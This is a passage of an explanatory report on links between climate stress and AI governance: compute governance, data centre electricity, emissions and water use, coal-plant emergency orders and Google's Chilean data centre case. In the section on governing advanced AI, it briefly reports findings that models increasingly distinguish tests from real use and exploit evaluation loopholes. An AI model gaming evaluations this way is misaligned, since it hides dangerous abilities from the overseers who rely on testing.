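# How climate stress and the governance of advanced AI affect each other

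## The links between climate stress and AI governance

Climate stress is the strain that heat, drought, floods, storms and slower changes in climate put on people, infrastructure and governments. AI governance is the set of laws, company practices and international arrangements that determine who may build powerful AI systems and under what safeguards. Each problem can make the other easier or harder to handle. The data centres that run AI use electricity and often water, a warmer climate puts pressure on both supplies, and the governments that would regulate AI also have to rebuild after floods. Yet the two are mostly handled by different ministries, researchers and campaigners, and people who discuss both in public tend to present them as competing for money and attention.

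### The competition view

One version of the rivalry comes from people who worry about catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. When Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of such dangers, he said that effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, had neglected climate change. They granted that it might matter, but turned to risks that seemed more important by their estimates. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that climate risk was falling because of progress on emissions and a better understanding of how strongly the planet warms in response to them. If anything, this strengthens the case for prioritizing other risks. *The real existential threat of AI* (Oxford University Press, 2024), a blog essay about AI's effect on the climate, gives the opposite ranking in its title.

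Climate and AI do compete for some limited resources, such as a legislature's sitting days and the number of large customers a power company can connect in a year. Money is a weaker example. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *AI data centers*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. But much of that is private capital, which is unlikely to have gone to climate projects such as sea walls otherwise.

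The larger flaw in the competition view is its assumption that each problem stays the same while the other gets attention. Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes that people often overlook how climate change and AI affect each other. In *The Overlooked Climate Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Amanta and Wilson (2025) mapped dozens of possible routes from AI to climate harm, many of which have little to do with data centres. For instance, cheaper logistics can lead people to ship more goods, fear of hacking can put households off networked heat pumps, and AI-made disinformation can turn voters against wind farms. They call these links "still emerging", and their article doesn't estimate how large they are.

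Specialist reviews have their own reasons for keeping the subjects apart. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) dropped environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. Its outlook still includes energy as a bottleneck that could slow AI progress before 2030.

### Five links

1. AI adds to demand for power and water. Chips turn electricity into heat, and operators spend more electricity, and in many designs water, to carry the heat away.
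2. Heat and drought constrain AI's physical plant. Data centres and chip factories both need reliable cooling and water, and in a dry year they share the supply with farms and households.
3. AI improves forecasts of weather and climate. Better warning gives farmers and officials time to prepare, provided that it reaches them and that they can act on it.
4. Disasters may weaken the governments that would regulate AI, by using up money, staff and political attention.
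5. Environmental politics can limit compute. Residents, regulators and legislators who object to pollution, water use or electricity bills can delay or block a data centre, whatever they think about AI safety.

The evidence for these links is bound to be uneven. Researchers can settle much of a dispute about power demand by metering it. It is harder to show that a flood weakened an AI regulator, because the effect would pass through budgets, elections and careers, and something else could explain the result at each step.

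### Why compute is a handle for governing AI

Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, and the work those chips do. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or limiting access to compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach, starting from the difficulty of controlling algorithms, datasets and trained models. Once any of these is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another.

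Frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability of their time, need many chips. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips announced by Amazon's cloud business would need more than 25 megawatts, based on 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server and excluding storage, networking and cooling. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that data centres typically cost $29 billion per gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) in late 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* breaks down total spending at some leading AI companies, where chips and computing time account for 54% to 62%.

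Buildings of that size are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using such images to help check compliance with future international agreements on AI. The images show buildings and their cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or recommending videos. Sastry and colleagues point out that to find out, a government would need the owners to monitor and report their customers' work, which raises privacy problems. A government or company that wanted to keep a site secret might also build it underground.

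Few firms supply AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch their finest features. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The United States has used the concentrated supply of chips to restrict China's access to advanced ones, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

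Compute is a rough guide to danger. Several governments place duties on developers whose models pass a threshold of training compute, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes policymakers who were worried about effects, such as threats to national security, for settling on inputs because inputs are easy to measure. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats as the most widely discussed threat to the whole approach. The thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews, including the one in the EU's AI Act, attach no duties to inference (running a finished model), although using more compute at that stage can make a model more capable.

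A limit on electricity restricts both training and inference, but it cannot target the dangerous work. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier developers, so a general cap on data centres would mostly affect other users.

AI data centres are large, expensive and fixed in place, and they use a lot of power. These traits make compute governable, but they also expose it to heat and drought and give neighbours reasons to object. A large data centre already has to go through a process of permitting and power allocation that Sastry and colleagues describe as complex. The officials who run this process can therefore affect where AI companies expand and how fast, even if they know little about AI safety. If they refuse a project, the company may build elsewhere, perhaps in a place with weaker rules of every kind.

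### What governing advanced AI takes

Much of the work is finding out what a model can do before its release. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) highlights three practices from the review by Bengio and colleagues: threat modelling, which works out how a system might cause harm; capability evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities; and incident reports, which gather evidence on what has gone wrong. Testing has become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

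In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage such risks. As of February 2026, though, most risk management was voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the same review, adds that developers often keep key information to themselves. A regulator who wants to rely on test results needs the legal power to demand them, people who can understand them, and penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company. An international agreement would need all this in several countries, plus some way for each to check on the others. Among other mechanisms, Sastry and colleagues explore an international registry of AI chips.

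Such a regulator depends on state capacity, which is a government's ability to raise money, keep skilled staff, make decisions and enforce them. The fourth link rests on the suspicion that a disaster uses up this same capacity. The same treasury pays for reconstruction and AI testing, and a parliament in emergency session has less time to debate model evaluations.

Weak AI regulation after a disaster does not by itself show that the disaster weakened the government's capacity, because a very capable government may choose to leave AI alone. The effect of lost capacity also depends on where it happens. Chip factories, developers and large data centres are in relatively few places, so the loss could matter a great deal for frontier AI if it affects a government that oversees them, but might change little elsewhere.

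### Risk factors and interacting crises

If climate stress did make an AI catastrophe more likely, it would be what Ord calls a risk factor: something that makes a catastrophe more likely without itself being that catastrophe. Ord borrowed the idea from public health. Researchers there count ill health disease by disease, but they also ask how much of it, across all diseases, would go away if nobody smoked. The equivalent sum for catastrophes is a subtraction:

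contribution of a factor = (chance of catastrophe as things stand) − (chance of catastrophe with the factor removed)

Ord's own example is war between great powers. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six, and guesses that removing the prospect of great-power war might cut that chance by as much as a tenth. That would be a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points, which on Ord's figures could match or exceed all natural risks combined. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, but the method is still useful because it compares the risk with and without a given factor. For climate stress, that means comparing the risk from AI in this world with the risk in a world with milder droughts, floods and storms. No dataset gives the difference, and it isn't known whether climate stress raises or lowers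 the risk. If environmental objections slowed the construction of data centres that a dangerous model needed, for example, climate politics might lower it.

Ord's subtraction does not show how a factor affects risk. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. The team, led from Cambridge with a co-author at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, combined research on global catastrophic risk with research on how trouble spreads through connected systems, known as systemic risk. The two fields had little contact before. Scholars of global catastrophic risk study worst cases, for which the paper's rough benchmark is the death of a tenth of humanity. Some systemic risk scholars write of a "polycrisis", in which crises become entangled and leave humanity worse off than the same crises would separately.

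The framework has four parts. A hazard is an event or process that could set off harm, and the paper's examples include climate change and advanced AI. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. Amplification is the process by which damage grows beyond the direct impact, as when a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. The paper's example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, because the world could warm very rapidly if the spraying stopped.

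They also use a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The chip supply chain looks similar. Relying on TSMC's factories has served the industry well, but a long interruption in Taiwan could affect almost every AI company at the same time.

In these terms, climate change is a hazard, and it can also raise vulnerability by leaving a government short of money and staff when an AI accident occurs. AI is a hazard that may also reduce vulnerability to the weather through forecasting. Arnscheidt and colleagues, citing Sastry's paper, also mention compute as a leverage point, a place where a well-aimed intervention could have an outsized effect. But they say their framework is not a complete causal model, and it assigns no probabilities. Almost any two problems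 can be described in its vocabulary, so a good description is weak evidence that they are connected, and showing a connection requires specific cases.

### The nine cases

Three cases concern AI's demands on power, water and air. Worldwide figures for data centre electricity and emissions measure the total demand and let readers judge whether a single site is large or small. The gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, show how that demand affects people living nearby, and test whether pollution rules can restrain a company that wants to build quickly. Water shortage in Chile and Taiwan bears on the physical limits to AI, because Chile is a dry country with data centres and Taiwan has the chip factories on which nearly everyone depends.

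This report includes three cases on environmental politics as a limit on compute because it can take very different legal forms. New York's pause on large data centres and the local votes of 2026 illustrate the moratorium, a blunt measure that temporarily bans building or permitting, often until a study or a new law is ready. A US bill that ties data centre construction to AI safety law is the most direct attempt to use construction as leverage over AI itself. The European rules on reporting energy use restrict little, but the report includes them to test whether environmental law can give AI regulators information they would otherwise lack.

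AI monsoon forecasts in India and AI climate models test the forecasting link. India is a demanding test because a forecast of the rains is useful only if farmers receive it in time to change what they plant or when. The only mathematical case is an economic model that treats AI policy and climate policy as parts of one problem. It tests the competition view more than any single link. Pakistan and California test whether disasters reduce the capacity to regulate. Pakistan has faced catastrophic floods on a tight budget, while California is rich, has frequent wildfires, and is home to several of the companies that build frontier models.

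## Electricity and emissions from data centres worldwide

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, roughly 1.7% of global demand. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) sets out the IEA's method and its central projection for 2030 of about 950 TWh, or some 3% of global demand. Data centre demand grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand at AI-focused data centres, which hold many chips specialised for training and running models, grew by 50%.

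### How the IEA counts

Nobody meters all the world's data centres, so the IEA works from equipment. It starts with the servers that manufacturers ship to data centres, using figures from the IT industry. The most important are servers with accelerators, the power-hungry chips that do most AI work. In simplified form, the sum is:

electricity used = (average power drawn by the servers) × (hours they run) × (overhead for cooling and power supply)

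Engineers measure a data centre's energy overhead by its power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity that enters the building divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The ratio is about 1.1 to 1.2 at the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 at older or smaller ones. Lowering it from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts a site's total electricity use by a quarter, but the cooling design largely determines the ratio when the site is built.

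Counting servers gives a more cautious estimate than adding up the projects that developers say they will build. In Texas, large customers, most of them data centres, had requested 63 gigawatts (GW) of grid connections by December 2024. By January 2026 the queue had grown to over 230 GW, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built. Chip supply provides a firmer upper limit. Analysts estimate that production of high-end memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027.

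With this method, the IEA still has to estimate how heavily servers are used, and company reports offer only a partial check. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the IEA's total for that year. The 110 TWh figure is partly indirect, because the IEA derived Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures.

The projection for 2030 assumes that growth in data centres' electricity use slows. Use would rise from 485 to 950 TWh in five years, or about 14% a year, compared with 17% in 2025. The slowdown is much sharper for AI-focused sites, whose use would roughly triple to 465 TWh. That is about 25% a year, half the latest rate of 50%. If the 50% rate continued, these sites alone would use more than 1,100 TWh in 2030.

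Spencer and Singh think shortages make such a path unlikely. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines, and in many places a grid connection can take five to ten years. The memory shortage could last at least until late 2027. Their high-growth case for the near term is therefore closer to the central case than it was in the IEA's 2025 report. The range widens after 2030 because factories and grids will have had time to catch up with demand. Growth could also be lower if AI earns less than investors hope and they stop funding new sites. The IEA's projection for 2025 was about right, but one year is limited evidence of how reliable such forecasts are.

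### Why energy per task falls while the total rises

According to Spencer and Singh, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months, or nearly threefold a year. Leading chips also do 30% to 40% more work per watt each year. Together, these two trends explain only about a fourfold fall a year.

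The rest of the savings has to come from how companies run their models. They process many users' queries in one batch, store results for reuse, calculate with less precise numbers and give simple jobs to smaller models. Google reported that its energy per text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. This figure covers only one product from one company, and savings of this size may not continue.

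A tenfold fall in energy use per task applies only when the task stays the same, and users are changing what they do with AI. They increasingly use agents, which plan a job, call on other software and check their own work over many steps, and reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Spencer and Singh compare the energy use of different tasks on one open model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A short text reply takes about 0.05 watt-hours (Wh), while an agentic task of four to six calls to the model, with reasoning switched on, takes about 50 Wh.

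That is a thousand times as much, and the number of calls explains little of the difference, since five short replies would need only 0.25 Wh. Nearly all of it comes from the amount of text the model has to process and write at each step.

To see how this affects the total, suppose a billion people each ask 20 short questions a day and then also start using agents.

| Daily use per person | Energy per person per day | A billion people for a year |
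|---|---|---|
| 20 text queries | 1 Wh | 0.4 TWh |
| 20 text queries and 1 agentic task | 51 Wh | 19 TWh |
| 20 text queries and 10 agentic tasks | 501 Wh | 183 TWh |

The total in the last row is more than a third of the electricity that all data centres used in 2025. If efficiency then improved tenfold, the total would fall back to 18 TWh, unless people ran more or longer tasks in response. They might well do so, because cheaper tasks attract more use (the Jevons paradox). An agent can also keep working while nobody is watching, so the hours in a person's day no longer limit demand.

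These figures are rough. They cover only the AI chips, and Ritchie suggests in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the rest of the equipment could roughly double them. The agentic figure is an estimate of scale for one model and one kind of job. The text figure is better supported, since companies reported similar numbers for their own services in 2025: 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt and 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query.

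Text replies therefore cannot account for the electricity demand that the IEA projects for data centres. Even at 1 Wh each, a high estimate, ten billion queries a day would use less than 4 TWh a year. According to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), data centres could generate more text in a year with the electricity they use now than all the world's adults could read.

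The new capacity must be for something else, such as training, video, agents or business uses that published figures don't cover. None of the companies that publish energy per query has said how it will divide its planned capacity among these uses. This is a problem for energy planners as well as for compute governance. Energy disclosure rules such as Europe's could help only if they required reporting on workloads as well as totals.

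### From electricity to emissions

The step from electricity to carbon dioxide is a multiplication:

emissions = electricity used × emissions per unit of electricity

The second term depends on the grid mix, the combination of sources that supplies the power. In the IEA's central projection, power stations generate a little over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030. This is more than the sites consume, presumably because some electricity is lost in power lines. Renewables provide about 360 TWh, gas 340 and nuclear almost 120. Coal provides around a fifth of the total, mostly in China.

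A modern gas plant on the grid typically emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a coal plant about 0.95. At those rates, gas power for data centres would emit about 140 million tonnes in 2030 and coal power about 190 million. Coal would cause more than half of the emissions while supplying a fifth of the electricity, so moving a data centre off a coal-heavy grid could cut its emissions by more than years of improvements to its cooling.

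The IEA projects that data centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's power sector. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that the sector's emissions will rise by 1% in 2026, partly because of the weather and partly because some countries burned more coal after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz raised gas prices. That one-year rise would be about half the share that the IEA expects data centres to have in 2035.

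### Clean power on paper and on the grid

Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Under a typical contract, known as a power purchase agreement, the company pays a wind or solar farm a fixed price for its output over many years. The IEA expects the electricity bought under such contracts to equal half of what commercial data centres use by 2027, up from less than a fifth in 2021.

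The electricity that physically reaches data centres is no cleaner than the world average. On Spencer and Singh's figures, renewables and nuclear together would supply slightly less than half of it in 2030. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that the same sources will provide half of all the world's electricity by then.

Carbon accounting has two standard methods for electricity, and companies can report the result of either. Location-based accounting multiplies a site's electricity use by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the power that the company has contracted to buy, wherever the generator is. A data centre that uses 1 TWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour has location-based emissions of 400,000 tonnes. If the company buys 1 TWh from solar farms in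 another state, the data centre's market-based emissions are zero, even though it runs on gas-fired power at night.

The market-based figure has some value, because a developer with a 15-year buyer can borrow money to build a solar farm that might not otherwise exist, and that farm displaces coal or gas. How much a contract achieves depends on whether it adds clean supply. Microsoft's deal to buy 835 megawatts from Three Mile Island will restart a reactor that had shut down. Amazon's contract for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant is for power from reactors that were already running. Amazon's reported emissions fall, but the plant's other customers may have to get their electricity elsewhere, possibly from gas. Contracts like Amazon's may still help, since a guaranteed buyer can give the owner a reason to keep an old reactor open or increase its output.

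One improvement is to match supply and demand by the hour rather than by the year. A company can then claim clean power at 2 a.m. only if its wind farms, batteries or reactors were delivering then. Google and Microsoft have set targets to do this by 2030. The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can meet up to 80% of demand hour by hour at about the same cost as annual matching. Meeting the rest costs more because it takes a lot of storage to get through a long spell without wind or sun.

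These pledges cover the source of the electricity but don't limit the amount. Electricity use at the four large companies rose 20% in 2024, according to their latest full-year figures. At that rate, a company has to increase its clean supply by a fifth each year just to keep the same share of its electricity clean. New technology will arrive too late to help much with the 2030 targets. Data centre companies have signed agreements linked to 45 GW of small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant, but most of the agreements are conditional and the first reactors should start up only around 2030.

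### A small share of the world, a large share of some grids

Data centres account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in global electricity demand to 2030. Warming is another source of growth. Evans (2026) reports in the Carbon Brief article *IEA* that the International Energy Agency expects demand for cooling to overtake demand for heating in 2026, and cooling to cause 40% of the rise in the use of energy services over the next decade. These shares measure different things, but they suggest that air conditioners are at least as serious a problem for energy planners as AI. Both loads can also rise together, because data centres need more cooling on the same hot afternoons as everyone else.

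Data centres cluster, and in some states, cities and regions they make up as much as 20% to 30% of electricity demand. The United States has about half of the world's data centre capacity, while countries that are home to 60% of the world's people have 9%. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to study 21 very large AI sites in the United States, each designed to draw between 600 megawatts and 5 gigawatts. All but two are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, and many will eventually use far more power than that city.

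In the Canadian province of Alberta, the government's efforts to attract data centres led to connection requests for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. The grid operator temporarily capped connections at 1.2 GW to keep the grid reliable, which also rationed the growth of compute in Alberta.

This concentration makes no difference to the climate, since a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. But the people nearby have to live with the smoke, noise, new power lines and sometimes higher bills, and they may gain little from the AI. A global share of 2% is therefore good evidence that AI is not a leading cause of climate change, but it doesn't measure the effects on people who live next to a new power plant.

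### Generating power on site

A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, but many wait much longer for a grid connection. In the United States, a growing number of developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas, as xAI has done in Southaven. Some see this as a temporary measure and would keep the turbines as backup once connected to the grid. Companies worldwide plan more than 100 GW of on-site gas capacity for data centres, the great majority of it in the United States.

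The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW to be in place by 2030, partly because construction has been slow to start. Its satellite tracking covers 63 planned plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. By February 2026, three-quarters of that capacity had not even reached site preparation, down from nearly 90% a year earlier.

On-site power is also expensive, mainly because data centres can tolerate almost no interruptions. Breakdowns and maintenance leave a gas turbine available for only 85% to 95% of the year. A 1 GW data centre without a grid connection therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, to keep running when some are out of action. A fault in the single pipeline that supplies them could still stop them all.

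Spencer and Singh estimate that electricity from less reliable gas turbines would cost roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Louisiana and Texas can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Turbines are even less attractive in Europe, where gas is expensive. They are also not well suited to AI. At one training site, demand jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, but a typical turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output, so batteries have to supply the difference.

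After allowing for spare turbines, the capacity in the IEA's range would serve 9 to 20 GW of data centre demand. If those sites run at an average of 70% of full load and their turbines are 40% efficient, as Spencer and Singh assume in their cost estimates, they would emit roughly 30 to 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about half a tonne per megawatt-hour. This practice was rare until 2024, but it could produce a sixth of the emissions that the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035.

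A company that runs its own gas plant on site depends less on the utility and the grid operator, whose queues now hold back the largest sites. This weakens one control available for AI governance but strengthens another, because the company takes on the legal duties of a power producer, including limits on air pollution, and needs turbines from a small group of manufacturers with full order books.

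### Emergency orders for coal plants

Demand from data centres can also affect climate policy, because when electricity use grows faster than supply, a government can present closing an old power plant as a threat to reliability. The IEA expects US consumption to rise by close to 2% in 2026, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry. The argument for delaying a closure has some force where utilities worry about shrinking reserves. Spencer and Singh describe such utilities and consider data centres a likely major factor in Texas and Virginia.

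The US Energy Department has gone much further, using emergency powers to stop coal plants from retiring. Its longest fight is over J.H. Campbell, a 64-year-old plant in western Michigan that was due to close in 2025. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, counts seven emergency orders for the plant since May 2025. The latest runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027, according to Headwaters Wire's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant available to meet emergency* (2026). Similar orders cover a coal plant in Colorado (Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Mitigates Blackout Risks by Keeping Colorado Coal Plant Online*, 2026) and more than one in Indiana (Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating*, 2026).

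*Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that a panel of three federal appeals judges threw out an earlier order for the Campbell plant in September 2026, ruling that the Department of Energy had exceeded its authority. The department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued a seventh order in November. Environmental groups call the new order illegal and are considering their options. A 90-day order is hard to stop through the courts because it can expire before judges rule on it, and the department can then issue another.

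Energy Secretary Chris Wright justifies the order by saying that the Midwest needs the plant to prevent blackouts and keep its electricity secure. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) says the order also reduces energy costs. Environmental groups respond that there is no evidence the plant has ever been needed to avoid a grid emergency, and they put the cost to Midwestern households at more than $600,000 a day.

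The critics have the better case on cost. Their daily figure works out to about $320 million since May 2025, and Walton reports that the plant's owner has spent more than $300 million to keep it open. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, tracks the cost of all such orders in six states and puts the total at over $600 million.

Their point about reliability is less decisive. Like insurance, a spare plant can be worth paying for even if it is never needed. But the department would need to show that the reliability risk in Michigan is large enough to justify the expense, and that coal is the cheapest way to guard against it. Data centre growth in Virginia or Texas doesn't show either.

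Keeping a few old plants open probably matters less for the climate than the wider changes in US policy. Daly reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has repealed limits on greenhouse gases from coal and gas power plants and is trying to prevent future administrations from regulating the plants' climate pollution. The government also plans to spend nearly $700 million to support coal plants and coal exports. These measures affect power for every customer, and the great majority have nothing to do with AI. If AI demand helps governments justify such measures, it could affect emissions more through policy than through the data centres themselves. It is hard to tell how much AI has contributed, because the Trump administration also wants to revive the coal industry for reasons unrelated to AI.

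## Water shortage: data centres in Chile and chip factories in Taiwan

Evaporating water is a cheap way to cool a data centre. Water is harder to move over long distances than electricity, so a site's effect on water supplies depends heavily on the river or aquifer it draws from.

### How cooling uses water

A large data centre typically moves heat outdoors through three circuits, as Masanet explains in *Estimating data center water use* (2026), a review of 31 studies. In the first, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips. The second, which usually contains chilled water, picks up that heat, and the third releases it outside. Many sites use evaporative cooling towers for the last step. Warm water falls through a stream of air in the tower, and part of it evaporates. The operator has to replace the evaporated water and the water it drains to keep minerals from building up. A dry cooler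 instead blows outside air over sealed pipes, much like a car's radiator, and needs almost no water once the pipes are full.

The phrase "closed loop" causes confusion because coolant can circulate past the chips in a sealed loop while a tower on the roof evaporates water to cool the loop. Filling the sealed loops takes little water. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water circuit of a data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment holds 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, about as much as three to eight US homes use indoors in a year. Anyone judging a claim about closed-loop cooling needs to know what equipment releases the heat outdoors.

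Withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part the user does not return, mostly because it evaporates. The difference is largest at power stations, some of which pass river water through once and return nearly all of it. Published figures for power stations reach more than 200 litres withdrawn per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity, but stay below 5 litres consumed.

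Data centres share responsibility for that water, and for evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. In simplified form, Masanet's sum is:

water consumed = (electricity used by the computing equipment × litres consumed on site per kWh) + (electricity used by the whole site × litres consumed per kWh generated)

A data centre can consume no water on site. The one studied in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a paper on language models' energy use, had no evaporative cooling, and all of its water consumption took place at power stations.

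Dry cooling has usually needed more electricity than evaporative cooling, so whether it saves water overall depends on how much water power stations consume. For example, a dry design might save 1 litre on site for each kWh of computing but use an extra 0.15 kWh. If power stations consume 1.1 litres per kWh, generating the extra electricity takes 0.17 litres, so dry cooling saves water overall. If they consume 7.6 litres per kWh, it takes 1.14 litres, slightly more than the site saves. Researchers have used both 1.1 and 7.6 litres per kWh for the US grid. Even at the higher figure, dry cooling could help a dry city if the power station is somewhere wetter.

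AI hardware may ease this trade-off. Liquid-cooled racks can run on coolant at 45°C, and by Masanet's rule of thumb, a dry cooler can then work without a chiller when the outside air is no hotter than 40°C. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) estimates that AI in China would consume 192 billion litres of water on site in 2028 if all of its data centres used evaporative cooling. Warmer coolant and dry coolers could avoid most of that water use.

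Heatwaves make data centre cooling more likely to fail. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in England passed 40°C for the first time on record, cooling failures at Google and Oracle data centres in London cut off some of their cloud customers. Both data centres at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, failed the same day, and staff had to work on paper. Cooling can also fail in cold weather. In November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading for hours at CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges. Operators can prepare for heat by installing bigger coolers and spare equipment, but drought is harder for them to handle alone because their neighbours depend on the same water.

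### Google's Cerrillos project

Central Chile has been in drought for more than 15 years. Groundwater under Santiago has fallen because users pump out more than rain and rivers replace. In 2019 Google applied to build a $200 million data centre in the city's Cerrillos district and planned to cool it with water from three wells on the site.

Google modelled the effects of pumping up to 169 litres per second, according to the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court that later heard the case. Pumping continuously at that rate would draw 14.6 million litres a day, or 5.3 billion a year. Semafor reports an expected use of 7.6 million litres a day, about half the maximum. For comparison, Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, one of its most water-intensive, consumed about 4.9 billion litres in 2024, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint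 of open AI models.

Chile had restricted new water rights in this aquifer in 2005 and stopped granting them altogether in November 2019. Neither step cancelled existing rights, and Google's local company held four older ones, which it had permission to move to the site. Officials therefore had to decide whether Google's use of these rights would make the shortage worse.

On 31 January 2020, the national water directorate wrote that a projected fall of 60 centimetres in well levels could be a significant harm, and that Google should propose ways to reduce its net extraction. The environmental assessment service asked for a clarification. A week later, the directorate reasoned that the previous holders of Google's water rights had never paid the fee Chile charges for leaving a right unused, so they had presumably been pumping all along and Google's wells would change nothing. In the same letter,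 it called the company's groundwater information deficient and conceded that only field data could complete the analysis. A regional commission approved the project on 24 February.

Residents and the municipality went to court. In 2022 Google proposed to replace the cooling towers with air-cooled equipment and stop using the groundwater, and every claimant except one resident withdrew. The judges still heard that resident's claim because the proposal had not changed the original permit.

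On 26 February 2024 the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental annulled part of the permit and suspended the rest. It found that the water directorate had contradicted itself, since the directorate had earlier insisted that owning a water right does not excuse a developer from assessing the effects of using it. The assessment service had also maintained that the environmental rules for approving a project did not cover climate change. The judges accepted that there was no express duty to consider it, but held that such a vulnerable aquifer called for an assessment under the worst conditions, including the effects of climate change. A model that projects well levels 30 years ahead will give results that are too optimistic if it assumes more rain than the aquifer will get.

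Knobloch reports in *Potential environmental impact* that Google dropped the application in September 2024 and said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Grüner and Abril (2025), in *Chilean activists block Google AI data center*, credit an environmental group with stopping the project. The dates suggest that local opposition did more than the ruling to save the water, since Google had offered to switch to air cooling two years before the judges decided. The ruling took away the company's permit and delayed it further. Neither the opposition nor the ruling limited how many chips Google could install in a new design.

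### The Quilicura wetland and Chilean policy

Google already runs a data centre in Quilicura, on Santiago's northern edge, where a 468-hectare wetland has been drying out. Blue Community's *Wetland but no Water* (2026) reproduces a newspaper report in which Rodrigo Vallejos, a law student and activist, describes watching this happen over five years. The wetland supports birds, and LatinAmerican Post notes that it also moderates heat, absorbs floods and replenishes irrigation water.

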